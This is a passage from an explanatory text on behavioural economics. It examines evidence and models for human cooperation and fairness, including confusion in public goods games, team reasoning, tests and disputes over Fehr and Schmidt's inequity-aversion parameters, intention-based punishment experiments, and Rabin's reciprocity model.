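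People might also cooperate with a computer out of habits they would not defend on reflection, or because they suspect that somebody collects its earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided this problem by using only human players and removing the possible motives one at a time. Groups of four had 10 tokens each, with *m* = 0.75.

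| What participants respond to | Where the other members' contributions come from | Motives that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of the other members | Their own choices | Reciprocity, conformity, inequity aversion, confusion |
| Average contribution of the other members | Choices of three people outside the group | Conformity, inequity aversion, confusion |
| Average contribution of the other members | Random numbers | Inequity aversion, confusion |
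| Three random numbers that affect nothing | Other random numbers | Confusion |

Participants still gave more when the irrelevant numbers were higher. Katuščák and Miklánek compared how steeply contributions rose in each version and attributed about two thirds of conditional cooperation to confusion and similar factors, such as anchoring on the number on the screen. They attributed a quarter to inequity aversion, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity. When separate groups saw only the first or the last version, the share due to confusion was 59%, or 45% among those who showed a good understanding of the instructions.

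Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied to the work with computers in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, giving participants more training. Their participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. At most 4% misunderstood the game according to their own test, which asked for the most profitable contribution when the others had given 30.

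Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to another question in the same data, on whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74% of participants in one of the two experiments got this wrong after passing the training quiz. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people believe their own choice can influence what others do in the same round. They also cite a study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard and colleagues in which about 40% failed a question similar to Wang's. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

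The gap between human and computer partners means that at least some contributions come from concern for other people. If Katuščák and Miklánek are roughly right, though, a count of conditional cooperators overstates the number of people with a high β, perhaps by a lot. Confusion may also help explain why contributions decline in repeated games. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what their groupmates had given. This suggests that many players stop contributing because they learn that it loses money, not because others have let them down.

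### When everyone wants the largest total

If neither player is confused and both are payoff-sum maximisers, they cooperate in the running example whatever they expect the other to do, since cooperating adds $4 to the total. In other prisoner's dilemmas, their choice can depend on that expectation. For example, with payoffs of 15 for a lone defector, 14 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, the total is 28 if both cooperate, 15 if only one does and 20 if neither does.

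Mutual defection is then an equilibrium even though both players want to maximise the total payoff. A player who expects the other to defect would reduce the total from 20 to 15 by cooperating. Cooperating becomes better once the probability that the other player cooperates is above 5/18, or about 28%, so moderate trust is enough. But unselfishness alone does not guarantee the best outcome, and the model doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

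The Hi-Lo game isolates this problem. Pulford and colleagues (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, describe it as a game with two equilibria, one of them better for both players:

| | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Almost anyone would choose High, but the usual theory gives no reason to. Each player does better with High if the other chooses it with a probability above 1/3, and with Low if the probability is below 1/3. Social preferences do not resolve this. Inequity aversion changes nothing because the payoffs are equal in every cell, and payoff-sum maximisation doubles every payoff, which leaves each player's best choice the same.

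### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" They called this team reasoning. A player who reasons this way looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group and then does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is High and High, so each player chooses High without first having to predict the other's choice. In both prisoner's dilemmas above, a team that wants the largest total payoff chooses mutual cooperation.

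Team reasoning differs from payoff-sum maximisation, although the goal may be the same. A payoff-sum maximiser picks the best reply to the other player's choice, taking that choice as given, while a team reasoner picks the best combination of choices for both players. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017), a review of the theory and evidence, finds it a convincing solution to Hi-Lo and a compelling explanation of cooperation in social dilemmas. Kantian morality, which tells people to choose what would be best if everyone chose it, leads to the same choices in these games.

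Team reasoning is risky when the other player may not be a team reasoner, and Bacharach's version of the theory allows for this. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability ω and otherwise defects. Each player gets 14 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 15. Compared with both players defecting, cooperation by team reasoners raises the total payoff by 8 when both players are team reasoners, which has probability ω², and lowers it by 5 when only one is, which has probability 2ω(1 − ω). Cooperating is therefore better for the team only if ω is above 5/9. Unlike the simple version of the theory, this one can explain why cooperation depends so much on what people expect of each other.

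Colman and co-authors tested team reasoning in two experiments, one with lifelike stories and one with abstract games. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for the group, and most players preferred the choice that team reasoning predicts. The result is clear evidence against selfish best replies, but players who cared about each other's payoffs might have chosen the same way.

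Players may also expect others to choose as they do. Suppose a selfish player in the running example believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *q*, whether that player cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 14*q* + 7(1 − *q*) and defecting 10*q* + 17(1 − *q*), so the selfish player cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%, without team reasoning or concern for others. Game theorists object that one player's choice does not cause the other's, but people may still reason this way.

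Choosing High in the Hi-Lo game is weak evidence for team reasoning, because simpler reasoning also leads to High. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) compares team reasoning with two rival theories. In cognitive hierarchy theory, the least sophisticated players choose at random and the others reply to players they think are less sophisticated. High is the better reply to a random choice because it pays 5 on average, against 2.50 for Low. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, players choose as if the other player will foresee their choice and make the best reply to it, which also favours High. With selfish players, though, both theories predict defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas team reasoning can explain both cooperation there and the choice of High.

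Team reasoning does not extend to games in which only one person's choice is at issue. A team that wants the largest total is indifferent between all gifts in the dictator game, as a payoff-sum maximiser is, and it would never turn down $2 out of $10, since rejection destroys the whole sum. The simple version of team reasoning also fails to explain the students who filled in their tables by matching the others. With *m* = 0.4 and four players, each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total regardless of what anyone else gives, so a team reasoner would have entered 20 in every row. A team could aim at equal shares instead of the largest total, but then most of the explanation would come from a dislike of inequality.

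## Whether one person's parameters hold across games

Fehr and Schmidt tested their 1999 parameter values on averages from different groups of people. A model can pass that test and still misdescribe many people. Suppose 40 people out of 100 have a high β by one measure, the model predicts that exactly those people will cooperate in another game, and 40 people do cooperate. The averages match. But if the two choices are unrelated, only about 16 people will both have a high β and cooperate, and the model's predictions will be wrong for about 48 of the 100.

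A model may also predict far too much cooperation overall but still be right that people with a higher β cooperate more often than others. To distinguish errors about overall cooperation from errors about individual differences, an experimenter needs the same people to play several games.

### Four games with the same players

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 Royal Holloway students, none of them studying economics, play four two-player games once each. The games were an ultimatum game over £20, a modified dictator game, a public goods game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The last two are versions of the running example in pounds. Everyone made decisions in both roles. They learned no results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random.

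In the ultimatum game, the students said whether they would accept each whole-pound offer. If *s* is the offer at which a student is indifferent, then

α = *s*/(20 − 2*s*).

A student who accepts £6 but rejects £5 is indifferent at about £5.50, which gives an α of 0.61.

Fehr and Schmidt had inferred β from proposers' offers, but offers also depend on what proposers expect responders to reject. In this sample, even a selfish proposer who knew the responders' answers would have offered half. Blanco and colleagues therefore used the modified dictator game, which consisted of 21 choices between taking £20 while the other person got nothing and giving both people the same amount *x*, which ran from £0 to £20. Someone who is indifferent between the two options has β = 1 − *x*/20. Someone who gives up the £20 for £11 each, but not for £10 each, has a β of about 0.475.

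Eleven students switched back and forth, so their choices gave no single value. The αs of the remaining 61 were distributed almost exactly as in the 1999 table, but their βs were somewhat higher, with 56% above one half instead of 40%.

Blanco and colleagues measured both α and β for each of 61 students. The correlation between the two was −0.03, so students who rejected low offers were neither more nor less willing than others to give up money when they were ahead. For 23 of the students (38%), β was larger than α. Fehr and Schmidt assume this doesn't happen, and their 1999 table relies on that assumption to pair the αs with the βs.

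Blanco and colleagues then used each student's α and β to predict four other decisions:

| Decision | Who should do it | Predicted | Actual | Among those who should | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 (55%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Contribute to the public good | β above 0.3 | 41 | 44 | 31 of 41 (76%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Cooperate after the first mover cooperated | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 (46%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
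| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The predicted and actual totals are close for offers and contributions, but the last two columns do not match the model's predictions. Under the model, a student with a β above 0.5 should offer half regardless of what they expect from the responder. Only 55% did, which was not significantly different from the other students. A student with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing regardless of what they expect, but 13 of 20 contributed, and ten of them gave at least half their money. Some of these students may have misunderstood the game. If students had known how α and β were distributed in the room, the model predicts that nobody would have contributed.

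Second movers show the opposite pattern. Their choice is the cleanest of the four tests because it doesn't depend on expectations, and the model predicted almost twice as much cooperation as there was. But it was partly right about who would cooperate. Students with a β above 0.3 cooperated more than twice as often as the others (p = 0.055), and the correlation between β and cooperation was 0.34. Reciprocity doesn't explain the shortfall, since people who reward kindness should cooperate more than their β implies.

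The prediction for first movers depends on their beliefs about how second movers will reply. In the sample, 41 of 61 students had a β above 0.3, so a first mover who knew this would expect a cooperative reply with probability *p* = 0.67. Cooperating is then worthwhile if α is below (7*p* − 3)/(10(1 − *p*)), which is 0.52. The model predicted 30 cooperators and there were 21. The difference is not statistically significant, but with 61 people a comparison of totals can miss large differences. At the individual level, α made no difference to whether a first mover cooperated.

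A single measurement of each parameter is noisy, and a sample this small could easily miss a weak link. But the students' choices were not random, since those who cooperated as second movers also offered more in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49), contributed more to the public good (0.41) and cooperated more often as first movers (0.43). The model does not explain the correlation between first-mover and second-mover cooperation. Blanco and colleagues suggest that cooperative people expect others to be like them.

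Twenty of the 61 students were consistent throughout. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their money, and eleven did none of these things. The nine were, if anything, a little more demanding than average as responders, although under the model a high α should have made them less willing to cooperate first. They may have been following a norm of cooperating and insisting that others do too.

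Blanco and colleagues fitted a single pair of parameters to everybody's choices and got α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, very near the 1999 averages of 0.85 and 0.315. On its own, this estimate would seem to confirm the 1999 values.

A different formula would not have helped much. The tests use only the order in which students rank on α and β, so a curved utility function would not change the results. Ockenfels and Bolton's model ranks people the same way if they differ only in how they trade money against their share. For two players, Charness and Rabin's formula without reciprocity is identical to the inequity-aversion formula, except that it allows a negative α. Blanco and colleagues think that inequity aversion stands in for different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. If so, a parameter measured in one game should predict behaviour in others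 where the same motive dominates, but it is hard to know in advance which games those are.

### The dispute over the 1999 values

Critics had already attacked the way Fehr and Schmidt chose their numbers. In March 2005 Avner Shaked, an economist at Bonn, emailed a pamphlet called *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005) to more than 300 game theorists. Fehr and Schmidt (2005) replied almost at once under the same title. The argument reached a journal five years later, when Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion to argue that the field should tighten its standards.

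The critics' best argument concerns the value β = 0.6, and Shaked set it out most fully in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006). Any value between 0.5 and 1 would have fitted the ultimatum offers equally well, but Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6 and then used the resulting population to explain other games. In the market where five responders compete, the model predicts a competitive result only if the proposer's β is below 5/6, and a value of 0.84 would have reduced the predicted share of competitive outcomes from 83% to 50%. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game with punishment, where *m* = 0.4, the players who enforce cooperation need a β of at least 0.6, so a value of 0.55 would not have fitted. Shaked concluded that Fehr and Schmidt had found parameters compatible with these experiments, but could not claim to have explained the results, because they chose the parameters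 when the results were already available.

Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never said the ultimatum data pointed to a unique distribution and had called their calculation a crude first test. They also defended β = 0.6 as plausible in itself. At that value, a person who is ahead will give up a dollar if the other person gains at least 66 cents. At β = 0.8, 25 cents would be enough, which they thought extreme.

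Their case was weaker for the punishment game, which requires people with both a high β and a high α. Fehr and Schmidt conceded that they had assumed the two go together, and Blanco and colleagues found that they don't. If α and β were unrelated, the 1999 shares would imply that 16% of people have both a β of 0.6 and an α of at least 1, instead of 40%. The estimate that 61% of groups could sustain full contributions depends on the 40% figure.

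Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt's claims had grown stronger. In 1999 they called their test "rather crude", but in a 2003 survey for the Econometric Society they wrote that the model gave "quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games. They replied that new experiments since 1999 had made them more confident.

Three papers about those experiments used a different population with only two types, in which 60% of people were selfish and 40% had α = 2 and β = 0.6. This drew a new complaint from Binmore and Shaked, who accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) pointed out that they had used the same two types in all three papers, had called this a simplification, and had reported the old values in footnotes. The games had several stages and players did not know each other's types, so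 even with two types the proofs took appendices of 10 to 20 pages.

That reasonably answers the charge of fitting each experiment separately, though it does not quite answer Shaked's more specific objection. The simplification merges the 30% of people with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 into the selfish group, but by his calculation they would behave like the fair-minded workers in these games.

In the contract experiments, an employer could offer a wage in advance and hope for effort (a trust contract), or offer a wage plus a voluntary bonus decided after seeing the effort (a bonus contract). Fehr and Schmidt's strongest argument for their model is that it ranks the two contracts without relying on particular parameter values. It predicts that bonus contracts do at least as well whatever the mixture of fair and selfish people, and in the experiment they did much better. Shaked replied that this is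 nearly trivial, because a bonus contract only adds a chance for the employer to pay more, and the result requires only that workers believe some employers will do so.

The model's finer predictions were mixed. With the two-type population, it predicted an average effort of 5.4, and workers chose 5.2. It predicted the average wage of 15 exactly, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 when employers paid 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that many employers paid something between nothing and an equal split, and that some paid a bonus on one occasion and none on another for the same effort.

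Fehr and Gächter ran their punishment game both with fixed groups and with groups that changed from round to round, and the fixed groups contributed more. Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had compared the model only with data from the fixed groups. Fehr and Schmidt replied that this made no difference, because with enough enforcers any level of contributions, from nothing to everything, is an equilibrium. But if low contributions would also have fit the model, the high ones are not much evidence for it.

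### Which charges the critics withdrew

According to Fehr and Schmidt, their critics withdrew two of the pamphlet's three main charges. One concerned the public goods theorem. In the printed version, nobody contributes if the number of players with a low β is greater than *m*(*n* − 1)/2, but Fehr and Schmidt also applied the theorem where the number equals that threshold, as in about 22% of the observations they compared it with. Shaked called this a false inference. Fehr and Schmidt showed that their proof covers the equal case and that the printed statement contained a typographical error, and Shaked dropped the point when he revised the pamphlet.

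The other charge was that Fehr and Schmidt had not shown that competition produces unequal outcomes among inequity-averse people. By 2010, Binmore and Shaked accepted that the model was "no worse" than self-interest at predicting the two market games, but they never gave up their third charge, the criticism of the parameters. In a rejoinder, again titled *Experimental Economics*, they denied having withdrawn anything and said their article had listed only a selection of their criticisms.

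Fehr and Schmidt defended their model by arguing that if one deviating person were enough to refute a theory, every theory of social behaviour would fail. Price theory predicts competitive markets well although its assumptions about people are false, and they suggested that a simple model of fairness may be useful in the same way. They added that experiments can at least refute a model with definite parameters, but not an appeal to unspecified norms. Blanco and colleagues are less comfortable with the comparison to price theory, because economists introduced social preference models specifically to describe people more accurately.

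Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis defended the model in the same journal issue, in *Blaming the Messenger* (2009). They argued that scepticism is the right attitude to accepting a theory, but not to proposing one. They did not mind how Fehr and Schmidt had arrived at their numbers, as long as other researchers tested those numbers on new data, which many had done. They also admitted that the experiments designed as strict tests had failed to support inequity aversion or its rivals.

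In the rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked noted that neither reply had disputed any statement of fact in their article, and that the only real question was whether it is scientific to proceed as Fehr and Schmidt had. The two sides largely agree on what happened in 1999. Eckel and Gintis have the stronger argument about the model's future, since a badly chosen parameter can still turn out to be right. But Shaked is right that Fehr and Schmidt's fit to the games with punishment and with competing responders was not independent evidence.

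### Estimates on new data

Eckel and Gintis compared the 1999 averages with estimates from four other studies. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest used an ultimatum game with a representative sample of Dutch adults, Goeree and Holt used a series of bargaining games, and Ellingsen and Johannesson used a game in which one side has to invest before bargaining. Daruvala asked students directly how much they would pay for more equality.

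| Sample | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 values | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Dutch adults | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Dutch adults under 35 with higher education | 1.02 | −0.27 |
| Students in bargaining games, as proposers | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Students in bargaining games, as responders | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Students in the investment game | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Students stating what they would pay | 0.95 | 0.34 |

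Eckel and Gintis stressed that most of these estimates do not differ significantly from the 1999 values. This is partly because some are very imprecise. The standard error of β for the Dutch adults is 0.92, so almost any estimate would not have differed significantly. The estimates of α are more reassuring because they are clearly positive in nearly every sample, but they come mostly from people who were bargaining. β changes considerably with the role a person plays, which fits Blanco and colleagues' suggestion that different roles bring out different motives.

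Nunnari and Pozzi later pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles in a meta-analysis and found averages of about 0.43 for α and 0.29 for β. At these values, a person would pay about 41 cents to give a dollar to somebody poorer and about 30 cents to take a dollar from somebody richer. The β is close to the 1999 average, but the α is only half as large, so a responder would reject offers below 23% of the money instead of 31%. Nunnari and Pozzi could not establish that α is larger than β on average, and they found no correlation between the two.

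Averages do not show whether each person's preferences are stable. In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt called for a statistical method that sorts people into a few types by their choices, without defining the types in advance. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) applied such a method to choices between divisions of money, some made after a kind or unkind move by the other person. There were three types. About half of the participants put a moderate positive weight on other people's payoffs, and about 40% put a larger weight on them, even when they themselves were behind. The remaining tenth were willing to pay to reduce the payoff of someone ahead of them, but were otherwise selfish. No purely selfish type emerged. Three months later the participants made the choices again, and nearly all of them were assigned to the same type as before.

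This is much more stability than Blanco and colleagues found, but the participants faced the same kind of decision both times. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment were also consistent across versions of the dictator game. In the 2025 version of their review, Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference.

Different kinds of prosocial behaviour seem to be fairly separate. In *Econographics*, Chapman and co-authors took eight measures of prosocial behaviour from each person in a representative sample of Americans and found that the measures fell into three nearly unrelated groups: generosity, which included trusting others and returning their trust; willingness to punish; and dislike of unequal payoffs. A person's gift in a dictator game is therefore a poor guide to whether they would pay to punish a free rider, although inequity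 aversion derives both from the same two parameters.

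## Intentions and the options a player did not choose

Blanco and colleagues suspected that different games bring out different motives in the same person. For example, a responder may turn down a low offer out of resentment at how the proposer behaved, which a utility function that depends only on payoffs cannot represent. Experimenters test for this by keeping the offer the same and changing the proposer's other options.

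### The same offer against four alternatives

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment in which proposers had only two options. If the responder rejected the offer, both players got nothing. One option was always to keep 8 and offer 2, and the other differed between four versions of the game. In one version both options were 8-2, so the proposer had no real choice.

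| Proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8-2 |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 45% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
| 8, 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10, 0 | 9% |

In all four versions, the responder can accept 2, which leaves the proposer 8, or reject, which leaves both with nothing, so invariance predicts the same rejection rate in each. The actual rates range from 9%, when the proposer could have kept everything, to 45%, when the proposer could have split the money evenly. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder rejects 8-2 if α is above 1/3, so the share of people with such an α would have to change with the option the proposer did not choose.

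Outcomes still matter, since 18% of responders rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, and they cannot have been punishing a decision. That 18% is two fifths of the rejection rate in the version where the proposer could have offered an even split. But when the proposer could have kept all 10, only half as many rejected as in the no-choice version, so some people who dislike the division will accept it from someone who could have treated them worse.

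Responders rejected 8-2 less often when the alternative was 2-8 than when it was 5-5. They seem to have found it easier to forgive a proposer for refusing the smaller share than for refusing an even split. Levine's model, in which the weight a player puts on another person's payoff depends on that person's character, may be able to accommodate such differences, because choosing 8-2 over 5-5 suggests more spite than choosing it over 10-0.

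Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as expected*, gave one side information about the proposer's options that the other side lacked, and behaviour changed with the information. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had done something similar with chips worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so that an equal division of the money meant giving the responder 75 of the 100 chips. Responders rejected unequal divisions of the money much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value. The payoffs were the same either way, but a proposer who knew about the difference did not have the excuse of ignorance.

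### Offers that nobody chose

Another way to remove the proposer's intentions is to let chance make the offer. In 1995, Sally Blount compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers from a random device and offers from a third person who had no stake in the result. Someone who rejects only to punish greed should accept any offer in the last two cases, while an inequity-averse responder should reject the same offers in all three.

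Responders were willing to accept considerably lower offers from the random device than from a proposer. They were not willing to accept lower offers from the third person, which is puzzling, since the proposer was just as blameless there. Fehr and Schmidt point out problems in the design that may have affected these results. In two of the three conditions, people decided as both proposer and responder before they knew which role they would have. In one, participants believed other people had made the offers, but the experimenters had made them, and participants received a flat fee whatever they decided.

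Later experiments without these problems support the result for random offers. Offerman (1999) found that people were 67% more likely to reduce another player's payoff after that player had chosen to hurt them than after a computer had made the same choice. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran a game in which player A could give player B up to 6 units, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from B. B could then send money back, or pay to reduce A's earnings by three units for each unit spent. Whatever amount was taken, B spent significantly more on reducing A's earnings when A had made the decision than when a random device had. Some B players also punished A after random losses.

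Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023), in *When Fairness Matters*, studied an ultimatum game among white and black Americans in which either a person or a lottery determined the offer. Responders were more likely to reject unequal offers in all conditions, including the lottery.

### Punishment that leaves the gap unchanged

An inequity-averse responder rejects an offer to narrow the payoff gap, and should accept if a rejection cannot narrow it. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) describes an experiment in which proposers chose between 5-5 and 8-2. In the standard version, 56% of responders rejected 8-2. In the other version, a rejection took 2 from each player, turning 8-2 into 6-0, and 19% still rejected. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts no rejections in this version, however much the responder dislikes being behind (α), because a responder who rejects gives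 up 2 and is still 6 behind. Ockenfels and Bolton's model also predicts none, because a rejection cuts the responder's share from 20% to zero.

Fehr and Schmidt read this as showing that about a third of ordinary rejections come from a pure wish to punish. The true share may well be higher, because rejection is a much weaker punishment in the second version. It still costs the responder 2 but takes only 2 from the proposer instead of 8, so someone who wants revenge may decide it isn't worth the cost.

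Public goods games give a similar result. In one condition, each unit a player spent on punishment took one unit from the punished player, so a cooperator could not narrow the payoff gap with a free rider by punishing. Even so, 51% of cooperators punished free riders, compared with 59% when each unit spent took away three.

### Rewards for kindness

There is less evidence that people reward good intentions. In a wage experiment by Charness (1996), workers put in more effort at higher wages even when a random device set the wage. When employers chose the wage themselves, effort was no higher at high wages and slightly lower at low ones. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (1998) let a first mover give up 100 units to raise the second mover's payoff by 400. Second movers were at least as generous in a control condition where the first mover had to make the ordinary choice and so could not do them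 this favour.

Cox compared second movers in a trust game, who decide how much to return to someone who has sent them money, with dictators who began with the same amounts for themselves and the other person. The second movers gave about a third more, a real but modest difference. The dictators had been sent nothing, so their gifts must come from something other than gratitude.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith found a larger effect, with two thirds of second movers responding kindly to a kind choice but only a third doing so when the first mover had no alternative. In the game where player A could give or take, B players also sent back significantly more when A had chosen to give than when a random device had made the choice. Fehr and Schmidt cautiously conclude in their 2006 survey that concern for equality and the total payoff matters more than intentions when people are generous, and that intentions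 matter more when people punish.

### Rabin's model: kindness and beliefs about beliefs

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, had already built a formal theory of such behaviour for two players who move at the same time. People in his model help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, but do both less when it means giving up more of their own payoff. To judge whether the other player is being kind, a player has to consider what the other player expects.

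Suppose a man and a woman choose separately between the opera and a boxing match. If both go to the opera, he gets 2 and she gets 1. If both go to the boxing, he gets 1 and she gets 2. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. He believes she will go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, she is choosing what is best for herself, and he goes. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, she is giving up 1 to deny him 2, and if he is angry enough he goes to the opera, giving up 1 to deny her 2.

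In both cases he chooses between the same two outcomes, meeting her at the boxing or being at the opera while she is at the boxing, but his preference reverses. No utility function of the payoffs or of the two players' actions can produce this reversal. Rabin therefore used a framework by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti in which utility may depend directly on beliefs.

He measured how kind player *i* is to player *j* by

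(what *j* gets − *j*'s equitable payoff) / (the most *j* could get − the least *j* could get),

where *i* takes *j*'s expected choice as given, and the most and the least are what *i* could bring about. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest payoff that *i* could give *j*, leaving out any outcome that is worse for one of them and no better for the other. Kindness runs from −1 to 1/2, and it is zero if nothing *i* does can affect *j*. Player *i* judges *j*'s kindness by the same formula, using what *i* believes *j* will do and what *i* believes *j* expects *i* to do. Each player's utility is then

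own payoff + (the other's kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

A player gains utility by returning kindness with kindness, and by returning unkindness with unkindness, since the second factor should be small when the other player is unkind. The 1 in that factor ensures that a person who has been treated badly ends up with a utility below their payoff, even after taking revenge, but it does not affect anyone's choice. In a fairness equilibrium, both players maximise this utility and all their beliefs are correct, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

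### The running example at different stakes

If every payoff in the running example is multiplied by *X*, mutual cooperation pays 14*X* each, mutual defection 10*X* each, a lone defector 17*X* and a lone cooperator 7*X*. A player who expects the other to cooperate can give them 14*X* by cooperating or 7*X* by defecting. The equitable payoff is 10.5*X* and the range is 7*X*, so cooperating has a kindness of 3.5/7 = 1/2 and defecting a kindness of −1/2. The kindness values are the same if the player expects the other to defect, since the other then gets 17*X* or 10*X*.

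| What both players expect | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 14*X* + 0.75 | 17*X* + 0.25 |
| Mutual defection | 7*X* − 0.75 | 10*X* − 0.25 |

If both players expect defection, defecting is better at any stakes, because it earns more money and punishes the other's unkindness. Mutual defection is therefore always a fairness equilibrium. If both expect cooperation, defecting earns 3*X* more but loses half a unit of fairness utility, so cooperating is at least as good only if *X* is at most 1/6. When *X* is 1/6, mutual cooperation pays each player $2.33 and exploiting a cooperator pays $2.83. At the original stakes of $14 and $17, only mutual defection is an equilibrium, although many people would cooperate. In Fehr and Schmidt's model the stakes make no difference, and a player with β of 0.3 or more cooperates with an expected cooperator at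 any *X*.

The exact threshold depends on the currency, so it should not be taken literally. Kindness is a pure number, while payoffs are in dollars or cents, and Fehr and Schmidt object that the formula adds the two. Rabin acknowledged that he had not set the units and that his results for particular games were only qualitative. An obvious fix is to multiply the kindness term by a personal weight *Y*. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium when *X* is at most *Y*/6, so in the original game *Y* must be at least 6.

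That value also works well for bargaining. Rabin analysed a seller and a buyer who name prices at the same moment, which is a form of the simultaneous ultimatum game. If the sum at stake is *S* dollars, the largest share a proposer can take in a fairness equilibrium is 2*S*/(2*S* + *Y*). For $10 this is 95% with *Y* = 1 and 77% with *Y* = 6, so a responder with *Y* = 6 holds out for at least 23%. But for $100, the same responder would settle for 3%. Slonim and Roth found in Slovakia that real responders do become less demanding as the stakes rise, but much more slowly.

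Rabin proved that the pattern is general. When payoffs are very small, the fairness equilibria are roughly the outcomes in which both players maximise each other's payoffs or both minimise them. When payoffs are very large, they are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria. He also proved that, for continuous versions of the kindness function, every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind. By his measure, a player who maximises their own payoff can be unkind but never kind.

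### What the kindness formula misses

The model predicts that player 1 defects if the rules force player 2 to cooperate, because player 1 then has nothing to be grateful for. In McCabe, Rigdon and Smith's experiment, fewer second movers were kind when the first mover had no choice, which fits the direction of this prediction. But a third of them were still kind, so the experiment does not support its extreme form. The model also wrongly predicts that dictators give nothing, because a recipient who cannot act has shown neither kindness nor unkindness.

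Rabin gave a case where he doubted his own model's prediction. One partner can dissolve a business and split its profits 5-5, or leave the money in and trust the other partner to share 6-6 instead of taking all 12. In the model the second partner always takes the 12, because if the second partner was going to share, trusting was the first partner's most profitable choice and so showed no kindness. But many people would feel an obligation to someone who had trusted them.

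The mini-ultimatum games allow a numerical test of the model. Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept. Choosing 8-2 then has a kindness of −1/2 if the alternative is 5-5 or 2-8, because in each case the responder gets the lower of two payoffs. Its kindness is 0 if there is no alternative and 1/2 if the alternative is 10-0. The model correctly predicts that rejections become less common as kindness increases, but it predicts none in the last two cases, where 18% and 9% of responders rejected. It also treats 8-2 as equally unkind whether the alternative is 5-5 or 2-8, but responders did not.

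### Later models

When players take turns, Rabin's model has some odd equilibria. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a second mover may cooperate whatever the first mover does, because the equilibrium requires the second mover's plan to be sensible only for the move the first mover actually makes. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the theory to any number of players and had them update their beliefs about each other's intentions at every step. Conditional cooperation is then an equilibrium of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. But the ultimatum game also has an equilibrium in which the proposer makes an offer the responder is certain to reject, because each believes the other wants to hurt them.

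Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also measured kindness in money instead of as a fraction of the possible range, so that reciprocity would not disappear at high stakes. This overcorrects, because doubling every payoff doubles the cost of a kind act but quadruples the utility from reciprocating, which is the product of two amounts of money. In the running example, higher stakes would then make mutual cooperation easier to sustain. The change does not explain the mini-ultimatum results either. The equitable payoff is still halfway between the responder's payoffs from the two options, so 8-2 falls short of it by 1.5 when the alternative is 5-5 and by 3 when it is 2-8. The model therefore predicts more resentment when the alternative is 2-8, but responders rejected 8-2 less often in that case.

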